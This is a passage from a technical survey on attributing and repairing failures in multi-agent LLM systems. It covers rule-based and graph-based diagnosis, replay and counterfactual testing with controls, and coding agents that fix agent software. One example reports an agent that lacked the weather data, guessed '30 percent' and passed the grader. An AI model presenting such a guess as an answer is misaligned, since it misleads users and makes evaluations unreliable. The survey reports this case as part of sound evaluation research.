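On all 29 logs combined, GPT-4o scored about 34 percent and GPT-5 about 31, although GPT-5 did better on the clear cases. The differences amount to only one or two logs, so they are weak evidence of which model is better, but they do show that unreliable labels can reverse a ranking. Ma and colleagues had a reason to look for weak labels, since their own method tests a diagnosis by changing the run and so doesn't need labels. But the original experts' doubts also suggest that some of the labels are unreliable.

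Poor prompting also caused some of the low accuracy. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the rules the labelers had followed, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs rose from 6 to 24 percent.

The restart experiments give a check that doesn't rely on anyone's reading of a log. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to mark the first mistake in each failed run. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The researchers then measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps, and it didn't drop at 64 of them. A human engineer did only somewhat better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 steps measured.

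The figure of 7 in 188 probably understates the judges' accuracy. In simulations, even the full restart procedure found the exact decisive step only 28 percent of the time, so some of the mismatch comes from noise in the reference. The direct measurements are harder to attribute to noise. The steps that models mark are often harmless ones that read like mistakes, or late actions that carry out an earlier bad decision. The decisive step was usually unremarkable, such as reading a file and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

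### AgentRx: checking the run against rules

Giving a judge evidence that someone can check is one way to make it less dependent on its impression of the log. AgentRx, the earlier example of an agent that only explains, does this. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages.

First, the software converts the log into a common format, with each step's agent, tool calls and results in fixed fields. Second, a language model writes rules. It bases the rules for the whole run on the tools' schemas (descriptions of what inputs a tool accepts and what it returns) and any written policy. It bases other rules on the task and what has happened up to a given step. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that must then pass.

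Third, the software goes through the run step by step, applies the relevant rules and records each violation with its evidence. Ordinary code checks rules about exact values, and a language model checks rules that need interpretation. In one case, a shop assistant agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. Following one of the rules, the software recounted the options in the tool's output and found that the number was wrong.

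Finally, a judge model reads the run, the violations and a checklist of nine failure types. It picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, and it can disregard a violation that seems irrelevant.

In the brake-cable run, a policy that orders must use the current month's prices would give a rule that any price list an agent opens must be for the same month as the order. Step 3 would break this rule, and the violation record would quote the May file name next to the June request. Step 5 would break a second rule, that the checking agent must open the current list before it approves anything. Step 4 would pass a rule that the purchasing agent's order must use the price reported to that agent. The judge would then have two violations and would probably choose step 3, because it comes first and explains the rejection.

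Barke and colleagues say they look for the first "unrecoverable" failure, which would suggest step 5. But their labelers marked the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover, which was step 3. Either way, the shop gets both violations with their evidence, which may help an engineer more than the choice of step does. The method also depends on what the shop has written down. With no policy about price lists, the model would have to infer the first rule from the request for June prices.

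The project's first benchmark had 115 failed runs, and the current version has 170. The table compares AgentRx, which uses GPT-5 as its judge, with GPT-5 working from the log without the added evidence.

| Failed runs | Judge alone, right step | AgentRx, right step |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents (42) | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6% | 36.4% |
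| Runs from two earlier collections (45) | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75 percent over earlier work, but that is a relative gain over an adapted Who&When prompt, which scored 18.8 percent on the retail runs. Over the plain judge, the gain is 2 to 13 percentage points. The AgentRx column also shows the score of the best setup for each group. On the cloud incidents, the best setup used the checklist alone, so the rules added nothing there. Those runs have a median of three steps, which is why every method does well on them.

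The rules help most in the retail runs, the only group with a written policy. This fits how the method works, but the groups also differ in other ways. The simpler version, which writes all the rules at once, costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

Rules can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and based its plan on having the file. The violation record flagged a safety filter that blocked a request at step 51, and the judge blamed the filter. The violation was real, but it was a late consequence of the orchestrator's mistake.

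### AgentTrace: walking back through a graph

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) uses no language model at the diagnosis stage. The software turns the log into a graph of actions, with an arrow wherever one action could have influenced another. It draws arrows between consecutive actions by the same agent, from sending a message to receiving it, and from producing a piece of data to using it. It then follows the arrows back from the visible error, up to ten levels, to collect every action that could have contributed.

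In the brake-cable run, the error is the rejection at step 6. Arrows lead back from there to the approval at step 5 and the order at step 4, and from those to the price report at step 3 and the original request at step 1. The walk rules out the website update at step 2 because no path leads from it to the error. That is only one step in this short run, but in a long run with many side tasks the walk could rule out most of the steps.

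The program then ranks the remaining actions with a weighted sum of 17 features. Position in the run has a weight of 0.70, connections in the graph have 0.20, and the rest goes to features such as the presence of words like "error" or "maybe" in the text. The ranking tends to favor early steps, so step 3 would probably come near the top, although step 1 might too. The exact order is hard to predict because the published formula averages a step's position counted from the start with its position counted from the end, and the two cancel out. None of the features measures whether the checking agent did its check.

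On Wang's benchmark, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9 percent of cases and took about a tenth of a second per run. A 2023 version of GPT-4 did so in 68.5 percent. Both scores are far higher than any on Who&When, probably largely because of how Wang made the test cases. All 550 are synthetic. For each one, a program generated a correct run of 8 to 15 actions from a template, inserted one bug at a chosen step and carried its effects forward to a visible error. The bug was at step 2 or 3 in 60 percent of cases, and position features alone were enough to find it in 87.3 percent.

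Wang argues that early decisions shape what follows, so the preference for early steps isn't only a product of the test design. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. Responsible steps clustered near the start in Magentic-One and the coding agent, but were spread across the run in their third system, which assembles a new team for each task. A method that relies so heavily on position would need new weights for each system, and teams shouldn't choose a tool based on the 94.9 percent figure until the method has been tested on natural failures.

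Other graph methods let a language model draw and read the graph, and have been tested on real failures. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to divide the log into actions and draw an arrow wherever a later action carried over a fault from an earlier one. Another agent starts at a suspicious action and works backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm in the original log that the fault came from there.

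On the short, automatically generated Who&When logs, Claude Opus 5 found the right step 46.4 percent of the time from the raw log and 55.2 percent with the full graph method. Much of the benefit for weaker models came from simply grouping consecutive steps by the same agent, which raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 20.6 to 48.4 percent without a graph. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points from the same grouping, presumably because it could already work out the structure. On the long Magentic-One logs, the full method reached 29.3 percent, no better than two earlier methods.

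Bakish and colleagues also report that 84 percent of their answers on the short logs fell within three steps of the label. This result is of limited use because those logs average nine steps, and the window spans seven.

In the brake-cable run, a graph of this kind would lead back from the rejected order to the wrong price and then to the May list. It would be less likely to point to step 5, because the checking agent added nothing to the order that a later step could reuse. These graphs are good at finding where faulty content entered a run, but weaker at finding what an agent failed to do.

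### Which methods need a finished run

Most of these methods work only after a run has ended, so they could not have stopped the shop's order from going out. The all-at-once prompt and binary search need the whole log. AgentTrace works back from a visible error, and CoLFA and the graphs from Bakish and colleagues work back from a failed result. DuoTrace scores each step against all the others in the same run.

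AgentRx could do part of its work during a run, because its step-by-step version writes and checks rules using only what has happened so far. It could flag the May price list at step 3, before anyone wrote an order. But its final judge is designed to explain a run that has already failed.

The step-by-step prompt from Who&When also goes through the log from the start, so in principle it could follow a live run. The difficulty is false alarms, since most of the runs a live monitor checks will succeed, whereas a judge of finished failures is given only runs in which something went wrong. When Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs in with the failures, the two GPT-6 models marked a mistake in eight of them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses a separate model to monitor a coding agent during its run. The model sees only the first part of the run, without the outcome, and predicts whether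 the run can still succeed.

Hardly any of this evidence covers agents that run at the same time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define their problem so that exactly one agent acts at each step, as do Chen and colleagues. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude asynchronous logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still assumes that agents take turns. Wang's synthetic cases include 50 with a "parallel analysis" pattern, but the runs came from templates, so no agents competed for shared data.

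Graphs that link steps by what passed between them don't need a single order of events across concurrent agents, but they can miss the cause of a stale read, which happens because information did not pass. In the canary case, tracing back from the wrong image ends at agent B's read of the old value. No arrow leads to agent A's repair, because B never used anything that came from it. Khan's stale-read detector checks for this kind of fault, and AgentRx could too if it had a suitable rule and an ordered log of both agents' reads and writes.

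## Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the failed execution

A debugger agent that blames step 3 of a log is predicting that the run would have succeeded if step 3 had gone differently. The log can't confirm this because it records only what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't separate a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. They mention a finding from MAST, the collection of annotated runs, that verification failures are common in successful runs too. A judge that spots a skipped check in a failed run may therefore have found something that made no difference to the outcome.

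The obvious way to test a diagnosis is to edit one point of the recorded run and let the agents continue from there. In the brake-cable run, an engineer could restore the system to its state just before step 3, tell the file agent to open the June price list, and see whether the supplier accepts the order. If it does, that supports the diagnosis. But the file agent might have opened the right list on a second try anyway, and ruling that out takes some care.

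### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), which Ma and colleagues built, automates this kind of test. It has four stages.

1. Split the run into attempts. A language model finds the steps where the system made a new plan, and DoVer cuts the log there.
2. Propose a faulty step. For each attempt, a model names an agent and a step and gives a reason.
3. Write an edit. A model turns the reason into new text for the orchestrator's plan or for one of its instructions to another agent.
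4. Continue from the edit. DoVer restores the state saved just before the faulty step, swaps in the new text and lets the agents carry on. It does this three times for each edit.

In one failed run, the task required finding an entry in NASA's online archive of astronomy pictures, but the web agent kept scrolling past it. DoVer replaced the orchestrator's instruction with a more specific one, to search the archive for the first week of August 2015 and look for certain keywords. The agents then found the entry and reached the right answer.

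An edit confirms a diagnosis if at least two of its three runs succeed. It refutes the diagnosis if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs and still got little closer to the answer. (A model judges progress against milestones from a human solution.) If they got noticeably closer without succeeding, the diagnosis is partly confirmed. All other results are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

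| Tasks | Edited attempts | Runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, web research | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, math problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

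The first three rows come from Magentic-One, and the last from a group of math agents built on another framework, AG2. GSMPlus has no human solution steps, so Ma and colleagues couldn't measure progress there.

Refuted diagnoses are also useful, because engineers can then look for the cause elsewhere. In one case, the diagnosis was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, so the edit added an instruction to open it. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, and when it did so again, the run still failed. A judge that only reads logs would have reported the same wrong diagnosis, with no rerun to contradict it.

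Many cases are inconclusive because DoVer changes only the orchestrator's text, so it can't fix another agent's code or give that agent a new tool. One edit told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down a single screen. After Ma and colleagues added the command and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. This suggests using the automated test to find missing abilities and having a person add them.

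DoVer also needs a system that saves its full state at every step and can resume from any step. Adding this to AG2 took about a thousand lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time. Ma and colleagues left out asynchronous logs, so they tell the model in its prompts that the agents work one at a time. If two agents run at once, the state just before one agent's step 3 might include the other agent halfway through a model call.

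The recovery rates probably overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, the models that diagnose the failure and write the edit can see the correct answer to the task. Their instructions forbid them to reveal it, but knowing the answer makes it much easier to see where a run went wrong, and a team debugging a live system usually won't have it. Second, Ma and colleagues don't report how often the same runs would have succeeded if rerun from the same point without the edit.

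The DoVer paper compares its method with two older ones, in which a model criticizes the final answer and then tries to improve on it. Neither older method solved any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. But they tried each task only once more, while DoVer made about four edits per task and ran each edit three times.

### How often a useless fix appears to work

Suppose a failed task succeeds in 10 percent of fresh runs. A team makes a change that does nothing at all, then reruns the task up to three times and stops at the first success. The chance that the change appears to work is

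1 − (1 − 0.1)³ = 1 − 0.729 = 0.271

or 27 percent. If the team tries four useless changes with three runs each, the chance of at least one success is 72 percent.

DoVer's rule of two successes in three runs is much stricter. On the same task, where fresh runs succeed 10 percent of the time, a useless edit has only a 2.8 percent chance of passing. That chance rises quickly as the task gets easier, reaching 22 percent when fresh runs succeed 30 percent of the time.

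This makes the DoVer results harder to interpret. Before any edits, the systems succeeded on 7 percent of the AssistantBench tasks, 10 percent of the GAIA tasks from Who&When, 42 percent of the easiest GAIA tasks and 91 percent of the math problems. The recovery rates follow the same order. Easier tasks may be easier to repair, but when a system solves 91 percent of its problems, some of the remaining failures probably happened by chance and would not recur in another run. The 49 percent recovery rate for math therefore most needs a comparison with reruns that leave out the edit.

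In studies of other agents, outcomes varied a lot from run to run. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents for web development, ran 980 tasks twice under equivalent conditions at temperature zero, and 11.5 percent of them passed in one run and failed in the other. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 runs, found that scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at higher settings.

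Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, set out to measure how much apparent repair is luck of this kind. They gave 200 web tasks to systems built on three frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed and had complete records. Three people independently marked the earliest step with a fixable error in each failed run, and a fourth reviewed their work. All three chose the same step in 74 percent of cases. The resulting collection is called SymFail.

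Luan and colleagues then tried three ways of repeating the whole task, with up to three attempts each. The first simply started again. The second showed the system its failed answer and asked it to reflect on possible mistakes, and the third also gave it instructions from a critic. Starting again did best, correcting 6.90 percent of failures, but its lead was too small to be statistically reliable. The feedback showed no sign of helping. This is weak evidence about debugger agents, because they read the log, while the two feedback methods used only the failed answer.

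A task that succeeded once can also fail by chance when rerun. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 such tasks three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the tasks failed at least once. A team that tests a fix on tasks that used to work may well see new failures that the fix didn't cause.

A rerun can also pass on a guess, even when nothing has been repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the observations. With either kind of feedback, the system correctly reported that it couldn't determine the answer. In the plain rerun, it answered 30 percent, said it was relying on general historical patterns, and passed because 30 percent was the expected answer.

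The 6.90 percent figure may understate what a true rerun can do. For CrewAI, Luan and colleagues count 254 model calls across the plain reruns, though those reruns should have included more than 500 attempts. Either some calls were not counted or many attempts ended before reaching a model.

### How SymTrace replays a failure

A full rerun samples every decision again, including the ones before the fault. SymTrace, which Luan and colleagues built, keeps the earlier part of the run fixed and lets only the rest vary.

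A recorder attaches to the points where the system calls a model or a tool. During the original run, it lets each call through and saves the request, the result and the call's position in the sequence of events. It also saves the task, the starting state, the settings and a graph of which events depended on which.

To replay the failure, SymTrace restarts the real system from the beginning. When the system calls a model or tool, SymTrace checks that the call's content and position match the next entry in the record. If they do, SymTrace returns the recorded result without contacting the model or tool. The system's code then processes that result as it did before and makes the same next call. If a call doesn't match, the replay stops.

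SymTrace adds an instruction to the request at the step chosen for repair, then sends the request to the live model. Every later call is also live, so the agents can take a new path.

In the brake-cable run, SymTrace would return the recorded results for steps 1 and 2. At step 3 it would add a note that the order needs June prices, and the file agent would choose a file again. The purchasing and checking agents would then continue with whatever price the file agent reported.

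The replay stops at a mismatch by design. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a prepared list of responses isn't enough if the agent asks a different question, and that a replay needs a rule for such calls. Without one, an agent might receive the answer to a question it never asked. But the strict rule can get in the way of testing a patch to the system's code. If the patch changes an early request, the replay stops before it reaches the fault.

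To see whether replay helps, Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce all 536 failures, three times each, by full rerun and by replay up to the marked step. They added no repair instruction. A model judged whether each new run had failed in the same way as the original.

| | Full rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over single attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

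Every replayed step matched the record exactly, so the remaining differences arose either after the switch to live calls or in the judging. In five of the 72 judgments checked, the judge had clearly missed a real reproduction. In some cases, the outside world had also changed. In one, Wikipedia had answered the original request normally but rejected the same request during the replay because it was receiving too many requests.

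In 71 percent of these cases, SymTrace had only two or three steps to replay before the marked one, and its advantage over a rerun was about 10 percentage points. With nine or more steps to replay, the advantage was about 26 points. Replay should therefore help most with long runs, which also take the most resources to repeat.

The table also shows that a rerun can avoid the original failure without solving the task. About 32 percent of full reruns didn't reproduce the original failure, yet no more than 6.90 percent of the failed tasks were solved in up to three tries. Most of the reruns that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way. An engineer who applies a fix, reruns the task and no longer sees the old error still has to check whether the task succeeded and whether any evidence supports the answer.

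### One targeted intervention

Luan and colleagues then used replay to test targeted repairs. As each step finishes, fixed rules check for four symptoms: a broken requirement, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between what the agent planned or claimed and what happened. A model can reject symptoms the rules found but can't add any. Once the combined score for a step passes a threshold, SymTrace replays the run up to that step and prompts the agent to reconsider, quoting the symptoms and the evidence. Neither the rules nor the model has access to the correct answer, which makes this a fairer test than DoVer's.

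| Method | Tries | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Whole task again, with a critic | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Whole task again, with self-reflection | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Whole task again, no feedback | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Specific evidence at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method did best on all three frameworks, repairing 16 percent of failures on AG2, 25 percent on CrewAI and 19 percent on Magentic-One. It beat general advice given at a random step by about 16 percentage points, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This comparison is the most informative because both methods got one try from a replayed history.

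The reason the method works is less clear, because the targeted method both chose a better step and gave better advice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Luan and colleagues didn't try restarting from the same suspicious steps without advice, which would have shown how many of those runs recover unaided. All 536 failures triggered an intervention, so it would also help to know how often the same threshold interrupts runs that are going well. The method left four in five failures unrepaired, although a stronger model than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they used, might do better.

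Some higher figures come from weaker tests. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports finding small, validated repairs for 42.7 percent of failed runs. But it validates a repair either by running the rest of the task or by predicting the outcome, and the prediction is itself an untested hypothesis.

### What a replay has to restore

A replay is a fair test only if it restores the system to its earlier state. According to Luan and colleagues, this requires that the code and settings stay the same, that the system's own code always responds to the same inputs in the same way, and that the record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.

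These conditions can fail even in a small simulation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, either 5 or 20 percent of the time. A fixed script replaced the model, so the model added no randomness. When they restored the saved states with the same random seed, the runs still differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one. The seed sets a fixed sequence of random numbers, but the saved states didn't record how far along that sequence the run had got. When they saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

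The obvious check of comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem, because five copies restored from the same saved state always matched and were all wrong in the same way. Only a comparison with the original run, or with one rebuilt from the start, revealed it. Comparing outcomes wouldn't have helped either, because the final grades matched in every case. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, there are no reported figures on how often restored runs match the originals for any method they reviewed, including DoVer.

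In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of phone and web apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and final verdict. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the additional mismatches without this reset were harmless differences in printed login expiry times. In four cases, though, the output and verdict matched but the database didn't, so a check of the printed output alone would have passed replays that left different data.

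Returning a recorded result doesn't repeat the action that produced it, which is another problem when agents use live services. If the log contains "image replaced", SymTrace can return those words, but nothing on the server changes. Of the 200 tasks behind SymFail, 70 involved changing data on a website, and Luan and colleagues kept all the failures in their results whether or not they had restored the external data. The method's guarantees therefore don't cover some of the repairs in those results.

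The canary case shows how this can mislead. Suppose a debugger agent proposes that agent B reread geo's image just before building the canary. That would have worked in the recorded run, because agent A had repaired geo by then. An engineer replays the run up to B's decision, and SymTrace returns A's recorded success message without touching the cluster. If the engineer had reset the cluster to its starting state, geo still has the wrong image, so B rereads the wrong value and a good fix appears to fail. If the engineer hadn't reset it, geo already has the right image from the original run, so B would get the right value even if it reread geo too early, and a bad fix could appear to work.

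The order of events is just as hard to restore. SymTrace records this order but uses it only to check the replay, and does not control which agent runs when. In the bicycle shop's original run, the purchasing agent read the inventory table before the stock agent corrected it. During a replay, recorded answers come back almost at once instead of after several seconds, so the stock agent may correct the table before the purchasing agent reads it. SymTrace would then detect that the calls were out of order and stop. This prevents a false result, but it leaves the engineer with no test for faults that depend on order.

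Another design would better handle calls that arrive in a different order. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up recorded results by the content of the request. For a tool call, the key is the tool's name and inputs. But two reads of the same inventory table have the same key, even if one returned 40 and the other 4. To reproduce a stale read, the key also has to include the version of the table that the agent read.

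Even when a replay reaches the right step, agents that run at the same time start racing again as soon as their calls go live. A fix may then appear to work because the timing happened to be favorable, a separate source of chance from the model's choice of tokens. Neither DoVer nor Luan and colleagues' experiments measure this timing effect. The three frameworks behind SymFail mostly coordinate their agents through conversation, a set workflow or a central orchestrator, and Luan and colleagues report no separate results for agents competing over shared data.

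### The same history, with and without the change

The remedy for a lucky rerun is a control. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action there with a corrected one, and let the agent continue five times. They then go back to the same moment, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue five more times. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

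effect = (successes with the change)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5

The experiments use a simulated online shop in which one agent handles refunds, recalls and damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, and before each test the software repeats every earlier action and checks that each result is the same as before. This avoids most of the problems with live services, but the study can't show how well the test works on them.

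In one 44-step run, the agent's email to a customer about compensation for late deliveries was incomplete. Seven of the models that diagnosed this run proposed a corrected email at step 43, and all five continuations from each correction succeeded. Only one of five succeeded with the original email, so the effect was 80 percentage points. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42, which made the outcome worse. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. Because the run often succeeded from step 42 without any change, a useless change there could easily have passed for a repair.

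Across 62 failures that the agents had tended to repeat, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, although the differences between models weren't statistically reliable. When Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. The agents recovered only 3.5 percent of the time on average when restarted just before their first irreversible action, and the failures had been chosen partly because such recoveries were rare. The chance of recovering without a fix evidently depends on where the run restarts, so the control has to restart from the same step as the run with the fix.

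A positive result shows that the change helps from that point, but not that the fault began there. As Canale and Soulis point out, if an agent skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. Both repairs to the brake-cable run, at steps 3 and 5, could therefore pass. This is useful to a team choosing a repair, because it can compare the two by how much they help without first deciding which step caused the failure.

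Five runs on each side are enough to detect only large effects. If the new email made no difference, a split of five successes to one would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. A split of three to one would occur about 26 percent of the time, so it is hardly evidence. A team needs roughly 60 runs on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 10 to 30 percent. Replay makes these runs cheaper because only the part after the change uses live models. The team should also try the fix on runs that used to succeed, again with a control, because more than half of such reruns failed without any fix in Luan and colleagues' experiment.

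For agents that run at the same time, the test has to control the order of events as well as the history. In the canary case, engineers could delay A's repair in a copy of the cluster until B has first read geo. Without the change, B would then build the wrong canary in nearly every run, which gives a much clearer comparison than waiting for the collision to happen by itself. With the change, B would reread geo and pick up the right image. The engineers should then move A's repair to just after the second read. The canary would be wrong again, a failure that testing only the first ordering would miss.

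## How well agents fix the code of agent systems

An edit that fixes one recorded run may save one order of brake cables, but next weekend's run will start from the same prompts and code and can fail in the same way. To prevent that, someone has to change the program that produces every run and then show that it fails less often. Coding agents now repair ordinary software well. On agent systems, they did very badly in 2025 and better in 2026, though the tests were small and the models are no longer current.

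### What a change can touch

For the bicycle shop's stale inventory count, a debugger agent could propose changes to at least five parts of the system.

- Prompt: tell the purchasing agent to reread the table before it orders.
- Tool definition: make the ordering tool ask for the version number of the count and refuse the order if that version is out of date.
- Orchestration code: start the purchasing agent only after the stock agent has finished.
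- Memory: delete saved counts after a minute, so that the agent has to look them up again.
- Model settings: use a faster model, which shortens the gap between reading and ordering.

These fixes aren't equally reliable. The new prompt makes the model likely to reread, but the model can still skip that step. The check in the tool works whatever the model does. Making one agent wait removes the overlap, but also loses the time the overlap saved. A faster model makes the fault rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

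Most fixes to agent systems change ordinary code. For *SelfHeal* (2026), Islam, Raza and Wardat collected 930 bugs in agent software from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums and sorted the fixes into 23 patterns. Only 5 to 7 percent of the fixes changed a prompt. The most common fix on Stack Overflow added a missing step, such as loading data, and the most common one on GitHub changed the value of a parameter. For *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* (2025), Rahardja, Liu and colleagues studied 201 issues from 16 agent systems. About a third concerned the code around the model, such as access settings, length limits and the parsing of replies, and 4.5 percent concerned prompts.

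Both collections reflect what people report in public. In the Stack Overflow posts, crashes outnumbered wrong outputs by more than ten to one, whereas most failures in Ma and colleagues' MAESTRO experiments were silent. Silent faults can also mislead people about which part to change. In one case from Islam and colleagues, an agent couldn't answer "What's my name?" from the chat history but could answer "Do you know my name?" The memory worked, but the model interpreted the two questions differently, which made the failure look like a memory fault.

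### Why the test has to be a pass rate

A conventional test that passes today will normally pass tomorrow if nobody changes the code. An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so a single pass is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose the purchasing agent places the right order in 70 percent of runs before a fix and in 90 percent afterwards. A single test run would usually pass even without the fix, and it would still fail one time in ten with it.

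The team can instead run the test 20 times and require at least 17 passes. The repaired program then meets the requirement 87 percent of the time, and the old one 11 percent.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a program passes all n runs, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 45 percent after 5 runs, 14 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 100. Some benchmarks now average over repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark that averages the scores of five attempts and gives a zero to any that fails an essential requirement.

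When agents run at the same time, the pass rate also depends on timing. Stand-ins for slow services can change the order of events, just as recorded answers can in a replay, so even a hundred passes might not be evidence that the stale read is fixed.

### One to seven successes in 150 attempts

In an early study, Rahardja and colleagues measured how often coding agents can fix agent software. They started from the 201 issues, which developers had already fixed, and tried to reproduce each one. For every issue, they wrote a test that had to fail on the faulty version and pass on the developers' fixed version. They repeated both runs three times and dropped any issue whose test gave inconsistent results. The work took about 500 hours and left 50 issues, which became AgentIssue-Bench.

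Three coding agents (SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) then received the issue report and the faulty code. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three times per issue. A patch counted as correct only if it passed the test and human reviewers judged it equivalent to the developers' fix.

The success rates ranged from 0.67 to 4.67 percent, or one to seven successes in 150 attempts. Rahardja and colleagues revised these figures down in October 2025 from the 3.33 to 12.67 percent reported in the paper's first version. The same coding agents had resolved 23 to 51 percent of issues in conventional software.

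The first version of *Can Agents Fix Agent Issues?* also breaks the results down by type of issue. Between them, the coding agents fixed 8 of the 14 issues in general utility code, such as logging and file handling, but only 2 of the 11 in the code around the model. None fixed an incompatibility with a model provider. These counts are probably too high, given the later revision, but the pattern is plausible. A missing library produces a clear error message, and agents' training data includes many similar errors. In one of the failures, the coding agent lacked information about which models accepted a parameter, and its patch sent the parameter to two models that didn't accept it.

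AgentIssue-Bench leaves out most faults that depend on timing or on a model's choices, because tests for them give inconsistent results. A fault that appears in 30 percent of runs has a 2.7 percent chance of appearing in all three test runs. The benchmark therefore measures repair on the agent bugs that are easiest to reproduce, and success rates were still very low.

### SelfHeal and its 37 silent bugs

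In April 2026, Islam and colleagues published AgentDefect, a benchmark of 37 bugs that produce a wrong result without an error message. All but one come from Stack Overflow, and all involve LangChain or LlamaIndex, two popular libraries for building agents. Each bug comes with the faulty code, a corrected version, a test and one sentence about what the user wanted.

The repair system, SelfHeal, uses two agents. The fix agent reads the faulty code and can look up written rules that explain when each of the 23 fix patterns applies and how to change the code. It can also search the web, except for the site that the bug came from. The critic agent compares the new code with the old, checks online that the library calls are valid, and accepts or rejects the fix, giving reasons. If the fix is rejected, the fix agent tries again, producing at most three versions in all.

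| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 12 of 37 | 13 | 15 |
| SWE-agent | 14 | – | – |
| SelfHeal without the fix rules | – | 15 | – |
| SelfHeal without web search | – | 17 | – |
| SelfHeal without the critic | – | 19 | – |
| Full SelfHeal | 20 | 22 | 21 |

The best system fixed 22 of 37 bugs, or 59 percent. The rules made the largest difference, which suggests that the models lacked up-to-date knowledge of these libraries more than general programming skill. The rules may help less elsewhere, because they came largely from the same website and libraries as the test bugs, even though Islam and colleagues left those bugs out when they wrote the rules. The critic can also read the test that is later used to judge each fix. That could have inflated the score, but probably by no more than three bugs, since the system without a critic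 still fixed 19.

Finding the fault was easier than repairing it. With Gemini 3 Pro, SelfHeal identified the right component for 34 of the 37 bugs and the right line for 27, but fixed only 22. A debugger agent can therefore be useful for locating bugs that it can't repair.

SelfHeal works on one file at a time and never runs the code. Islam and colleagues say it would need changes before it could handle larger systems. The one-file limit matters for the shop's fault, which arises between the code of two agents. Because SelfHeal doesn't run the code, it also can't check whether a fix raises the pass rate. None of the 23 fix patterns deals with coordinating access to shared data, so a debugger that relied on them would have no rule for a stale read.

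### Where success rates stand now

The coding agents in AgentIssue-Bench used models from 2024, and SelfHeal used models from 2025, so neither study shows what the models of late 2026 can do. Agents improved quickly on ordinary Python projects. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), SWE-agent originally resolved about 12.5 percent of the issues in the benchmark SWE-bench. The best agents passed 50 percent on a checked subset by late 2024 and 70 percent by late 2025.

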